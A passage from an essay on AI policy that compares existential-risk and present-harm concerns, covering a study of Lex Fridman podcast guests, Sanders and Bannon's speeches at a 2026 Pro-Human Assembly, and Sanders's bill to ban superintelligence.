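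Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both considered extinction unacceptable but disagreed about how fast AI would advance and whether people could recover from its failures. New evidence could in principle narrow these disagreements. But Koçak and colleagues compared people's views within each topic, whereas the distraction argument is about which topic should come first, which depends much more on values.

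### Sanders and Bannon

The two concerns have begun to appear together in politics. On 15 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, and Steve Bannon, a former strategist in Trump's White House, spoke one after the other at the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Attendees included senators from both parties, religious leaders, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots.

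The Irish Times quotes a long passage in which Sanders discussed lost jobs, lonely teenagers, mass surveillance and threats to elections before the loss of control over AI. That order would suit the advice in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, where Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction haven't mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about harms close to people's lives, such as job losses and mental health problems. They support this with a test of messages on 1,063 people. Several of the team work for advocacy organisations, and the test measured what persuades people rather than whether talk of extinction distracts them from present harms. Still, if they are right, people campaigning about extinction risk have a practical reason to keep talking about present harms.

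Bannon shared Sanders's hostility to the companies' owners but not his view of the danger. "We're not doomers," he said, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* reports that he also accused the companies of exploiting the crisis to create "a moat, a cartel". His accusation is close to Gebru's suspicion, but he draws very different conclusions.

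The two men also wanted different remedies. Sanders called for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI. According to Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home, and to remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories. Sanders announced a bill, while Bannon said the answer was "not legislation" but executive action by Trump. WKAR reported "little sign of agreement" on how to regulate AI.

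Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented their bill eight days later. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could be punished by up to 20 years in prison. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. House Speaker Mike Johnson had already rejected a moratorium because "we will lose the race to China". The House still planned a vote that week on protecting households from the energy costs of data centres.

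These provisions leave out most of the harms in Sanders's speech. The new department might address some of them in its rules, but neither the ban nor the pause would help someone who loses her job to a model already on sale. Sanders and his allies can address those harms through other bills, and whether they do will be a better test than his speech of whether talk of extinction draws legislators' attention away from present harms.
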